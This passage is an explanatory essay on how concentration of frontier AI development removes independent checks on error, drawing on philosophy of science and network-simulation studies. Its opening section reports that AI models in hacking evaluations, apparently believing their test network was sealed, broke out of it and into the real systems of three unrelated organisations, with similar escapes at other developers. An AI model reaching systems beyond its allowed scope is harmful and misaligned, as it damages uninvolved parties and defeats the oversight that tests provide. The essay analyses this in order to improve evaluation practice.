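# Frontier AI Development in Few Hands and the Loss of Independent Checks on Error

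## What is an independent check on error, and how can concentration remove it?

An independent check is a test of a claim or system by someone whose chance of missing an error does not depend on whether the first party missed it. A second laboratory that repeats an experiment can provide one, as can an engineer who tests software that other people wrote. *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the idea that people need critics to find their mistakes back at least to John Stuart Mill, Charles Sanders Peirce and Karl Popper. A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, called frontier models, and they draw on similar data, methods and people. If those companies also make the same mistakes, everyone in a position to find an error at one of them may miss it.

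### A flawed safety test

In the spring and summer of 2026 the AI company Anthropic tested how well its Claude models could break into computers. The tests took place in an environment belonging to Irregular, a startup that tests models for several AI companies. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a simulated network. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. In six test runs, the earliest in April, models got into the real systems of three organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the fault arose from a misunderstanding between the two companies that neither noticed until late July.

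Four people might have caught the flaw sooner: a colleague of the testers, a hired evaluator, a researcher at a rival developer and an academic.

The colleague could have read the transcripts and network logs at any time, but would have needed a reason to doubt that the environment was sealed. Someone who assumes it was sealed will interpret a model's encounter with a real website as part of the simulation, as the models themselves mostly did.

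Irregular, the hired evaluator, could see the network settings most directly. But it would have been checking its own work, and it would have had to compare those settings with what Anthropic was telling the models. A second evaluator with access to both could also have made that comparison.

A rival without access to Anthropic's transcripts could still help by finding a related fault in its own tests and publishing it, and roughly this happened. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability. The cause was different from the one at Anthropic, but the news gave Anthropic a reason to look. On 23 July it began a review that covered 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had identified all three incidents. OpenAI had meanwhile missed the same fault as Anthropic in its own dealings with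 Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that it had learned from Irregular on 29 July that its models, too, had reached the internet from the supposedly sealed environment. Meta's models had done so as well, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Because all three developers were exposed to the same flaw, they did not provide three independent checks on it.

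The academic would have needed the transcripts, the network settings and access to the models, including one that Anthropic had no plans to release. Published material would not have been enough. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. An academic who found a flaw would also need somewhere to report it. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* for better ways for third parties to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI.

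A checker in this case therefore needed to see the evidence and to start from a different assumption than the testers did. The people with the best access to the evidence were also the most likely to share the testers' assumption.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A developer is an organisation that trains its own frontier models, not one that only tests, adapts or uses them.

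The model is a large network of numerical values, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how these values are set by training rather than by hand. The developer gathers a very large amount of text and other material, much of it from the internet, and filters out duplicates and harmful content. In pretraining, the model processes this material and, in the case of text, predicts what comes next, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a lot of information but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

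Further training, or post-training, shapes how the model behaves. The developer may train it on examples of good answers. People may also rate its outputs, and training then makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. For mathematics and programming, where software can often verify a result, the developer can reward correct solutions directly. Some developers also use distillation, in which a "student" model is trained to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which may come from another organisation.

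Developers alternate this training with evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves. Before release, they also look for dangerous abilities, sometimes with the usual safeguards switched off, as in the exercises at Irregular. They then build the model into a product and either keep the weights private and sell access, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight".

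Errors can enter at every stage of development, and different people can notice them. If test questions have leaked into the training data, a model's score will overstate its ability, and an outsider who cannot inspect the data will struggle to prove the leak. If the people who rate answers prefer confident ones, the model may learn to sound confident even when it should be cautious. Even a test without a technical fault may measure the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap," in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

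### What makes a check independent

Suppose that a second tester misses one flaw in five overall. If she also misses one in five of the flaws that the first tester missed, her check is independent. If she misses four in five of those, most of what got past the first tester will get past her as well, however careful she is in general. In symbols, with A for the first tester and B for the second, independence requires

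P(B misses the error | A missed it) = P(B misses the error).

Independence in this sense is a matter of degree, and it depends on which two checkers are being compared and on the kind of error. An outside tester can be a good check on a developer's estimate of how well a model hacks but no check on whether the test network is sealed.

Engineers usually define independence by how the work is organised. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National Academies report by a committee that examined the US Space Shuttle's software, sets out three requirements. Technical independence means the checkers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. Managerial independence means they choose what to test, by which methods and when. Financial independence means the developer does not control their budget. NASA's *SWE-141*,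 a current rule for the agency's most critical missions, keeps all three.

Such arrangements make it more likely that checkers will catch what developers miss, but they cannot guarantee it. The committee warned that a tool shared by developers and checkers can hide errors from both, and it asked for extra tests of any such tool. Similarly, *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) explains that two experiments often share sources of systematic error even when their data, apparatus and teams are all separate. The committee also reported a US Air Force finding that the farther checkers were from daily development, the later their results arrived.

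An independent check catches errors only if somebody carries it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that scientists repeat only some results and accept many others on trust, even though independent repetition is prominent in the popular picture of science. A rival with the skill to test a claim provides no protection unless it also has the time and a motive to do so.

### Number, independence and variety

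Arguments about concentration tend to conflate the number, independence and variety of developers. Independence depends on whether developers' mistakes coincide, and variety on how far their data, methods and assumptions differ. Variety often produces independence, which is why people confuse the two, but either can occur without much of the other.

Open-weight models show that a field can have many participants but little variety. Anyone may download such a model, adapt it and publish the result. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked these adaptations on Hugging Face, the main public platform for them, and found that 69% of new ones in February 2026 started from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen's share had been at least 40% since May 2025. The groups that publish adaptations are not developers in the strict sense, since they do not train frontier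 models of their own. However many groups there are, a flaw in Qwen's pretraining could carry over into most of what they publish. University researchers also often use Qwen. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among research papers that used a single model family, Qwen made up 49.9% of the open-weight choices. Laboratories with separate staff and funding may therefore be studying the same model family.

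Particle physics is the contrary case, with few groups but much variety. The Tevatron, a collider near Chicago, had only two general-purpose detectors, CDF and DØ, each with its own collaboration of physicists. Originally, CDF tracked particles inside a large superconducting magnet, while DØ had no central magnetic field and relied on a device of uranium and liquid argon to measure energy. In *Motivation for Two Detectors at a Particle Physics Collider*, Grannis and Montgomery (2023), both DØ veterans, recount several occasions on which one experiment corrected the other. In the 1990s CDF observed more high-energy jets of particles than theory predicted, a possible sign that the constituents of the proton have parts of their own, but DØ's more precise data contradicted it.

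DØ later needed correction too. In 2008 it published a mass for a particle called the Ωb. CDF's measurement a year later disagreed with it, and so did one from a third experiment after that. DØ's physicists reviewed their work further and could not find a mistake, but they conceded that others should disregard the result.

Differences in detector design do not fully explain these corrections. Upgrades around 2000 made the two detectors more alike, and both the Ωb case and a 2011 dispute came after that. In 2011, CDF saw signs of a new particle with a mass of 144 GeV. DØ closely followed CDF's method of analysis and found no such signal. Separate data and separate people were enough to expose a false signal, even with a similar method. However, a second group does not always settle the matter. DØ reported evidence for another particle, the X(5568), but four other experiments did not find it,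 and physicists have not agreed on why.

Groups can also use different methods without being fully independent. In February 2001, the publicly funded Human Genome Project and the company Celera each presented a draft of the human genome. The public project mapped the genome roughly and then read it segment by segment, while Celera read randomly selected pieces. But according to *Genomic Approaches to the Genetics of Alcoholism*, Celera combined its own readings with the public project's data, so an error in that data could have passed into both drafts. Agreement between the drafts was therefore weaker evidence of their accuracy than the difference in method would suggest.

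### Market power, political power and lost checks

Concentration in AI worries people for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski raises three of them in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He worries about market power, fearing that a few companies will control a basic economic resource, much as others might once have controlled the internet, and decide who may build on it. He also worries about political power, and objects to private companies acting as governors of a technology. His example is an Anthropic policy, since reversed, that could silently degrade answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. He was troubled most by the company's assumption that the decision was its own to make.

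He also writes that "safety is error correction" and credits progress in medicine, aviation and engineering to people who could openly challenge assumptions. He does not examine a case from any of those fields, so he asserts rather than shows that wide participation reduces errors.

AI development can lose independent checks on error without any developer gaining much power over customers or the public. A single public laboratory that gave its models away and answered to an elected parliament would have no customers to exploit and limited power to govern on its own account, but if its staff misread a safety test, there would be no other developer to notice. If twenty competing companies all adapted one base model and bought their tests from one supplier, customers could switch freely among them and no company would dominate, but a flaw in the base model or the tests might affect all twenty.

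### How concentration can remove checks

Concentration can remove checks in four ways. Counting developers would reveal only one of them, the loss of groups, because the other three can occur even when there are many developers.

- Fewer groups: when developers merge, drop out or never reach the frontier, fewer teams work separately on the same problem.
- Shared inputs: developers that rely on the same data, methods, staff or outside testers, or that train on each other's outputs, can take in the same error.
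- Shared incentives: companies that compete for the same customers and investors may neglect the same questions, even if none of them copies another.
- Restricted access: outsiders cannot test what developers keep to themselves, and it remains unclear, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges, how to give assessors meaningful access while preventing misuse and theft.

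## Why would several research groups catch errors that one group misses?

When a research group disappears, its field loses a check on error only if that group would have noticed something the others miss. Philosophers of science have given two reasons to expect that it would. Helen Longino argues that people who share an assumption have trouble seeing it, so they need critics who do not share it. Philip Kitcher argues that a community should spread its effort over several methods, even when everyone agrees which is best. Kitcher's argument applies even if the groups share the same assumptions, as long as they work on different things.

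### Longino's argument from hidden assumptions

Longino's four-step argument in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* begins with the gap between data and the hypotheses people draw from them.

1. Data do not settle on their own which hypothesis they support. They may show that two things occur together, for example, while the hypothesis is that one causes the other.
2. People bridge the gap with background assumptions, so the same data can support different hypotheses for people who assume different things.
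3. An assumption can dominate a group simply because everyone holds it or nobody notices it.
4. A group therefore needs criticism from people with other points of view, or its own preferences may decide what it accepts.

The flawed safety test at Irregular is an example of the second and third steps. A log showed a model reaching a real website, but only someone who doubted that the network was sealed would have taken this as evidence of an escape.

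*The Third Way* (Kitcher 2002), a review of a later book by Longino, discusses an example from the study of primates. Before the 1970s, research on dominance concentrated on aggression among males. Women then entered the field in large numbers and paid attention to other kinds of events. They showed that apparently subordinate males could reproduce successfully by making friends with females, a possibility earlier researchers had not considered. The case shows that newcomers can supply a missing hypothesis, but it doesn't show how often they do.

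### Longino's four conditions

Conversation can reinforce a bias as well as correct it, so Longino sets four conditions that a community must meet before its agreement counts as knowledge. She wrote them for scientific communities in general, but they can also apply to a field of a few secretive companies.

People need publicly recognised venues where they can criticise evidence, methods and assumptions. AI companies partly meet this condition by publishing reports that anyone may dispute. But as Brundage and colleagues observed, those reports rarely give the exact conditions of a test. The mistaken assumption at Irregular concerned network settings that no outside critic could see.

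The community must also change its beliefs in response to criticism. Physicists once failed to do this. In 1932 John von Neumann published a supposed proof that no deterministic theory with hidden variables could underlie quantum mechanics. Rubin and Schneider recount in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that Grete Hermann found a flaw in the proof in 1935, but her criticism had no impact. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964. AI companies can react much faster. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. However, if a company ignores a private warning, outsiders may never learn of it.

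Longino's third condition is a set of public standards that anyone may use to judge claims and that must themselves be open to criticism. Three developers tested models in Irregular's environment, which gave them something like a common standard, but outsiders could not inspect the part of the environment that was wrong.

Longino's last condition is equality of intellectual authority, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "tempered" equality. Any point of view may contribute at first, but people can lose their standing if they fail to engage with criticism. Agreement must not result from economic or political power. A field of secretive companies fails this condition most clearly, because an academic who cannot run an unreleased model cannot effectively dispute a test of it, however well she has answered her critics.

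A company's claims may be true even if its field meets none of the four conditions. But agreement among companies is then weaker evidence for those claims, because the people most likely to challenge them have had little chance to do so.

### Kitcher's objections to Longino

Kitcher at first accused Longino of relativism. He thought she equated truth with what a community accepts, which would leave no principled way to call an accepted belief wrong. He also insisted that nothing false can count as knowledge.

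Wray (1999), in *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology*, replies that Kitcher misread Longino. She accepts that people choose by convention how to classify things, but once they have chosen, convention does not determine which description is right. She also distinguishes knowledge from opinion by whether a belief emerged from criticism under her four conditions. She does leave truth out of her definition of knowledge, partly because scientists also express what they know in models, such as a wire model of DNA, which are neither true nor false.

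The case for outside critics depends little on which definition of knowledge is right in this dispute. Irregular's machines were connected to the internet whatever anyone believed, and a critic with a different assumption was more likely to find that out.

By 2002 Kitcher agreed with much of Longino's position, including her criticism of his earlier view that science aims at a single complete account of nature. He still thought her account of a democratic scientific community lacked detail, and he complained that she treated two separate problems as one. In the "Millian problem", named after John Stuart Mill, a community never considers the right hypothesis because it has excluded the people who would have thought of it. In the "interest problem", the community's conclusions are correct but serve only some people's needs, as when medical research favours the diseases of rich countries.

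Only the Millian problem is about missed errors, and more variety among researchers may solve it. The interest problem calls for a change in how institutions allocate money. If the public gained a say in what AI companies work on, the companies might serve more people's needs, but their researchers could still share the same mistaken assumption.

### Kitcher's argument for spreading bets

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, makes a case for variety that does not depend on hidden assumptions. He imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess and build models, and everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance. So they all use X-rays, and they never find the structure, because only model-building would have worked. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have done better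 if some had built models.

The argument assumes that adding people to a method raises its chance of success, but that after some point each person adds less than the one before. It also assumes that the community needs only one success, no matter whose it is. Once enough people are working on the stronger method, the next person will therefore do more good by working on the weaker one.

The same reasoning applies to a search for errors. Suppose that ten researchers are looking for a hidden fault in a system. If n of them use method A, they find it with probability 0.7n/(n + 1). If n of them use method B, the probability is 0.4n/(n + 1). Suppose also that whether one method succeeds has no bearing on whether the other does. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

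1 − (1 − chance for A) × (1 − chance for B).

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance for A | Chance for B | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

Seven and three is the best split, but most of the gain comes from moving the first person from A to B. That person adds less than 0.01 to the chance of finding the fault as the tenth member of the A team, but adds 0.07 when working alone on B.

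Each researcher may still choose A. Someone working alone has a 0.35 chance of success with A and 0.20 with B. Someone who sees nine colleagues working on A can join a team with a 0.64 chance of success or work alone on B with a 0.20 chance. Anyone who only wants to be using the method that works will join the nine.

The benefit of splitting also depends on the methods failing separately. If B succeeded only when A did, the seven-three split would give only a 0.61 probability of finding the fault, and the community would do better to put everyone on A.

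Kitcher himself assumed, to simplify the algebra, that the two methods could not both succeed. For one type of method, he supposed that n people succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. If the community has N people, the best number to put on the stronger method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k,

where p₁ belongs to the stronger method and p₂ to the weaker. Splitting pays whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. Large communities, methods that respond quickly to extra staff and small differences between methods all favour a split.

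Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical calculations seemed to show that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it. He also thinks chemistry benefited from the few chemists who clung to the phlogiston theory of burning, which failed. In his view, a community can benefit from giving an idea a proper chance even if it turns out to be wrong.

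### How credit affects the split

Kitcher suggests that ambition can lead researchers to divide their labour well. Suppose each successful method earns a prize, which goes to a random member of its team. With all ten researchers on method A, each has about a 6% chance of winning, while someone who leaves for method B has a 20% chance. People will keep leaving until there are seven on A and three on B, when nobody can gain by moving. Self-interest happens to produce the best split in this example, and Kitcher shows more generally that it can come close under some conditions.

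Michael Strevens applied this idea to the "priority rule", by which science rewards the first person to make a discovery and gives the rest little or nothing. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), he argues that the rule helps allocate resources efficiently among research programmes. Researchers weigh a programme's chance of success against the credit they could expect from it, so more of them join the promising programmes, but not all join the same one.

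Rubin and Schneider doubt that credit works so neatly. Scientists tend to credit a discovery to the first person they hear made it, which favours well-connected people and can keep scientists from dividing the work in the best way.

A more serious problem for catching errors is that the priority rule gives researchers little reason to check one another's work. Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* that the rule systematically discourages them from repeating earlier work, since the second group to get a result gets almost no credit. Rewarding researchers for being first may therefore spread them over many methods and still leave their published mistakes uncorrected.

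### Searching an unknown landscape

Kitcher and Strevens both assume that researchers can estimate each method's chance of success, which real scientists often cannot do. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, dropped that assumption and simulated scientists exploring a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square represents one approach to a topic, and its height represents the importance of what that approach would reveal. The grid has two hills, and the scientists learn its shape only by moving around.

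The simulation compared three types of scientist. "Controls" ignore everyone else and climb when they can, "followers" prefer squares that others have already visited, and "mavericks" avoid those squares. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, in an average of 80 rounds. Ten controls found both in 95% of runs but typically needed thousands of rounds, and ten followers never found both. A community of 400 followers explored only 17% of the important approaches. Adding ten mavericks raised this to 28%, partly because followers who had become stuck began to move again.

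Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture of followers and mavericks is best. But in their model, 400 mavericks with no followers explored 90% of the important approaches, so the case for a mixture also depends on assuming that mavericks cost more. Johanna Thoma (2015) objected that the model favours a community of only mavericks, and attributed this to implausible modelling choices. In Thoma's version, a mixture helps if researchers can switch to fairly different topics and know about work unlike their own. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) identified errors in the original analysis and argued that seeking novelty is not always the best strategy.

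The simulated scientists also always learn the truth about any square they visit, so the community can overlook an approach but cannot get a result wrong. The model therefore supports variety in searching for ideas more directly than variety in checking them.

### When a few managements choose the split

Academic scientists mostly divide their labour by responding to grants, prizes and each other's findings. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* describes the resulting coordination as "neither planned nor explicit". In a field of a few companies, managers make many of the decisions about who works on what.

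In Kitcher's model, having a manager assign the work could be an improvement. A manager who wants the fault found and knows the odds can send three people to method B. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people adopt them. A large community can get stuck on one method because nobody gains by being the only one to leave, but a laboratory director can move a whole group at once. Some approaches to AI may be like this, since a lone researcher cannot train a frontier model.

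The drawback is that one person's estimate of the odds then decides for everyone. If ten researchers judge for themselves and only one favours B, the chance of finding the fault is 0.70, but if a single manager decides and thinks B is worthless, it stays at 0.64. Having several companies helps only if their managers judge differently. A manager who cares about the company's success rather than the whole field's may also choose A for the same reason each of the ten researchers did. A prize for being first could push companies to try different methods, but a company that copies a rival's method may still be able to sell the result.

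Longino's argument gives less reason to trust a planner, however capable. A manager can assign people to a second method only after thinking of it, and cannot plan around an assumption that nobody in the company has noticed. Wray cites the sociologist Joseph Ben-David's research on universities as evidence that decentralised academic systems respond better to criticism and new ideas than centralised ones. That evidence applies only loosely to AI companies, because universities publish most of their work and companies can keep theirs secret.

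## When does variety among researchers help, and when does it only cause delay?

Kitcher's chemists choose a method and stick with it, but real researchers switch methods as results come in. If an early result is misleading and everyone hears of it, they may all drop the better method and never collect the evidence that would have corrected them. A community therefore needs transient diversity, meaning a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for people to test the options and then gives way to agreement. The community may settle on a mistake if the variety ends too early, and people waste effort on ideas that have already failed if it lasts too long.

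### How medicine dropped the bacterial theory of ulcers

In 1875 two bacteriologists, Bottcher and Letulle, proposed that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. At almost the same time, others began to suspect excess acid. Evidence supported both theories for decades. Several researchers saw spiral bacteria in the stomachs of people and animals before 1900, and in 1915 doctors found that antacids relieved the symptoms of ulcers.

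In 1954 the prominent gastroenterologist Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria. He concluded that earlier sightings came from contaminated samples. Most researchers then abandoned the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, and hardly anyone studied it for about 20 years. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, by all reports very successfully, but he could not get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him.

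Palmer had used a Gram stain, which does not show this bacterium well. A silver stain would have revealed it, but doctors used that mainly for nerve tissue. In 1979 Robin Warren used a silver stain and saw the bacteria. By then specialists had noticed that ulcers came back when patients stopped treatment for stomach acid. Warren and Barry Marshall published their findings in 1984, but most of their colleagues still believed Palmer. Marshall became so frustrated that he drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Other researchers later replicated the work, and the two men won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

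The researchers who believed Palmer each had good reason to move on, because a large and careful study outweighed a few scattered reports. But nearly all of them moved on at once, which left almost nobody to find the mistake.

### Zollman's model

Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), explains how a community can lose a good idea this way. He uses a model by two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Doctors have an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a belief between 0 and 1, which is the probability she gives to the new treatment being better. Every round then has the same steps:

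1. Each doctor uses the treatment she thinks is better, so she picks the new one if her belief is above 0.5.
2. She sees how well it worked on her patients.
3. She learns the results of her neighbours, meaning the doctors with whom she has a link.
4. She updates her belief on all these results by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

The doctors already know how well the old treatment works, so they learn only from the results of the new one. If they all go back to the old treatment, they get no more evidence about the new one and never have a reason to try it again.

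Zollman gives an example with four researchers, A to D. The new treatment really is better, but the two who try it, C and D, are unlucky. Each gets a result that has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Someone who starts with belief p and hears both results ends up with the belief

0.4²p / (0.4²p + 0.6²(1 − p)).

For D, who starts at 0.66, this gives 0.1056 / (0.1056 + 0.1224), or 0.46. The last column of the table shows a variant in which C and D each exchange results with A and B but not with each other.

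| Researcher | Starting belief | Treatment used | Belief if everyone shares results | Belief if C and D do not hear from each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | old | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | old | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | new | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | new | 0.46 | 0.56 |

When everyone shares, all four end up below 0.5 and give up the better treatment for good. The chance of this much bad luck is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. When C and D do not hear from each other, D stays above 0.5 and keeps using the new treatment, and A and B see her results. If her good results outnumber her bad ones by three, B will start using it too. But if her next result is bad, D will give up as well, so fewer links improve the odds of success but don't guarantee it.

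### Reliability and speed

Zollman ran 10,000 simulations for each of several small groups and compared three networks. In a ring, each researcher hears from two neighbours. A wheel is a ring in which one member is also linked to everyone. In a complete network, everyone hears from everyone. At every group size, researchers found the better treatment most often in the ring and least often in the complete network. In a later rerun of the model with ten researchers, they succeeded in 89% of runs in the complete network and 97% in the ring.

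But the complete network was much faster. Zollman tested every possible network of three to six people and found the same trade-off between speed and reliability. In four of the five most reliable six-person networks, removing any link would have split the group. The five fastest were either complete or missing at most three links.

Unlucky results influence more people in a complete network. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed treatment in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. When only one person was still using the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round.

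If the old treatment is better, every network eventually settles on it, and fewer links between researchers only cause delay. Researchers gain from slower communication only when they are about to drop the better option, and they cannot know at the time whether they are. Zollman therefore thinks the right balance depends on how harmful a mistake would be compared with a delay.

Stubbornness can also preserve variety. In a later version of the model, Zollman made researchers unsure about both treatments and gave each an imagined record of past successes and failures. A longer record made a researcher's mind harder to change. With short records, the ring was again the most reliable network. When records could contain up to about 3,000 successes and 3,000 failures, the networks did about equally well, and with higher limits the complete network did best. Its members kept testing both treatments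 for a long time, and because they shared all their results, the evidence eventually persuaded everyone. Either stubbornness or limited communication can keep researchers from abandoning a good idea, but the two together can make a disagreement almost permanent. Stubborn researchers on a ring often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

### When fewer links stop helping

In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated them with other values. With ten researchers who each treated 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage over the complete network fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups and larger samples also reduced the advantage. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original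 success rates, the ring succeeded every time and the complete network 99.12% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

Fewer links between researchers help only when a problem is hard, whether because there are few researchers, little data or almost no difference between the options. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that good evidence is also scarce in these cases, so it seems odd to respond by sharing less of it. They would rather have researchers keep testing options that look worse, or require more data before accepting or rejecting a theory. They are more confident about transient diversity itself, which was necessary in all the models they discuss.

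Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, likewise found that cutting links is only one way to make a community more accurate. They also looked at the community's size, the strength of people's initial beliefs and how people learn, and concluded that greater accuracy often takes a lot of resources.

Experiments with people give less clear results. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) says that limiting information sometimes helped laboratory groups by encouraging them to try different things, and he cites an experiment by Mason and Watts among others. But *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) says Mason and Watts found the opposite, with better-connected groups doing better even on complex problems. People's behaviour was apparently noisy enough to preserve variety anyway.

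According to *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a network that gradually gains links can do better than any fixed one, because its members explore separately at first and pool their findings later.

### Copying what looks successful

Zollman's doctors can be unlucky, but they measure success correctly, whereas in many fields a theory can look better than it is. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) reports 2,301 simulations of scientists who face this problem. Each scientist samples an artificial world in which patches of regular structure lie among random noise, and builds a theory in the form of a small neural network. The scientists exchange data and copy parts of one another's theories. They can judge a theory only by how well it fits the data they have collected, while Louis and Dubova can also test it against the true structure of the world.

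The simulated scientists consistently overrated their theories. They overrated them more when they preferred to copy whichever theory looked most successful, because they then explored fewer possibilities. They dropped poor theories quickly but failed to find better ones. More complex worlds made the problem worse. When Louis and Dubova tuned the scientists' social habits to make their theories look as successful as possible, the theories became less accurate.

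AI developers are in a similar position because of the evaluation gap between test results and real use. If they all copy the method with the best test scores, they may end up with a method that is good only at passing the tests.

### Taking advice from the same AI

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) asked what happens when scientists get advice from the same AI system. A monoculture is a state in which many results depend on the same or very similar methods. They simulated 100 research teams, each making 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to do its research. A team developing a drug, for example, must decide how to analyse its data and how to involve patients. In the main results, the value of each decision depends on nine others, so a choice that works for one team may not work for another.

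The AI can advise on ten of the decisions. Each team can also change 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 decisions without help, depending on how broad its skills are. In each round a team has a 10% chance of looking at its most successful neighbour. Otherwise it asks the AI or tries changing one decision itself. It adopts a change only if its results improve. Fazelpour and colleagues varied how often teams asked the AI, from 12.5% to 87.5% of the rounds when they did not look at a neighbour. They ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with those of similar communities without AI.

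In the basic version, the AI tells every team to copy the best team's choices on the ten decisions it covers, whatever each team has chosen for the other ten. When the two halves of the problem were largely separate, with at least 80% of the dependencies lying within one half or the other, low or moderate use of the AI led to better final results. At 70% or less, the AI helped little at best, and heavy use did harm. On average, variety among the teams fell by 25%.

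Loss of variety wasn't always bad, since teams sometimes converged on better methods. But early success didn't reliably predict the final outcome. Teams with narrow skills kept a small part of their early gains, while teams with broad skills often ended up worse off than if they had never had the AI, because they had more to lose by giving up their own exploration.

Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the AI recommended the choices of a random team from the top tenth, which helped only when the two halves were fairly separate. In the second, the AI told each team which single change would help that team most. This improved results on both separable and tightly connected problems, and at low rates of use it preserved or slightly increased variety. Teams did even better if they spent more of their own effort on the decisions the AI did not cover.

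Personalised advice would be harder to give in reality than in the simulation, where the AI knows everything about a team's approach and exactly what each change would do. However, a version of the AI that made some mistakes did only slightly worse. The simulated teams also know at once whether advice has helped, so bad advice sets them back by no more than a round. Real researchers may follow a bad recommendation for years before they notice. Fazelpour and colleagues therefore expect unsuitable advice to do far more harm in real science.

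### Sharing estimates and sharing verdicts

In most of these models, each researcher holds one set of beliefs at a time. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated "pluralist" researchers, who keep two rival theories in mind and give each a degree of support. "Monist" researchers have only one set of estimates. The rival theories were simplified from eighteenth-century chemistry. In one, burning releases a substance called phlogiston, so a burnt solid should lose mass, while in the other, burning takes up oxygen, so the solid should gain mass.

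Hallgren and colleagues ran three main experiments, each 50 times:

- Sixteen pluralists saw all the evidence and shared everything. For 80 rounds burning reduced mass, and then it began to increase it. The group went through a period of uncertainty and switched to oxygen, but only after a delay.
- Eight researchers saw only how much gas the burning material took up, and eight saw only the change in mass, which was an increase throughout. When they shared only what each theory predicted, the gas group favoured phlogiston and the mass group oxygen. When they also shared which theory they supported, both groups favoured oxygen.
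- Twenty-four researchers saw the evidence change after 80 rounds, but from then on 20 of them received only weak evidence on gas and mass. Within the 600 rounds, those 20 fully switched to oxygen only if researchers told one another which theory they supported. If they shared only predictions, the 20 predicted slightly better but moved towards oxygen even more slowly than if they had shared nothing.

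Hallgren and colleagues conclude that models of science need to include pluralists. This follows partly from how their model is built, because a monist in it cannot represent a choice between theories and so cannot switch between them. Their more informative finding is that people who share their measurements may still need to tell one another what they conclude from them.

In a further test with 24 researchers, the switch to oxygen spread faster through a complete network than through a ring. This is consistent with Zollman's result, because these researchers receive evidence on both theories whatever they believe, so they can't lose an idea by neglecting it. Zollman's doctors stop learning about a treatment when they stop using it. Close communication is risky when people must keep using an approach to learn whether it works. Hallgren and colleagues did not test whether preserving an unpopular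 theory helps, since both theories were available throughout and nobody chose which experiments to do.

### Preserving variety without hiding results

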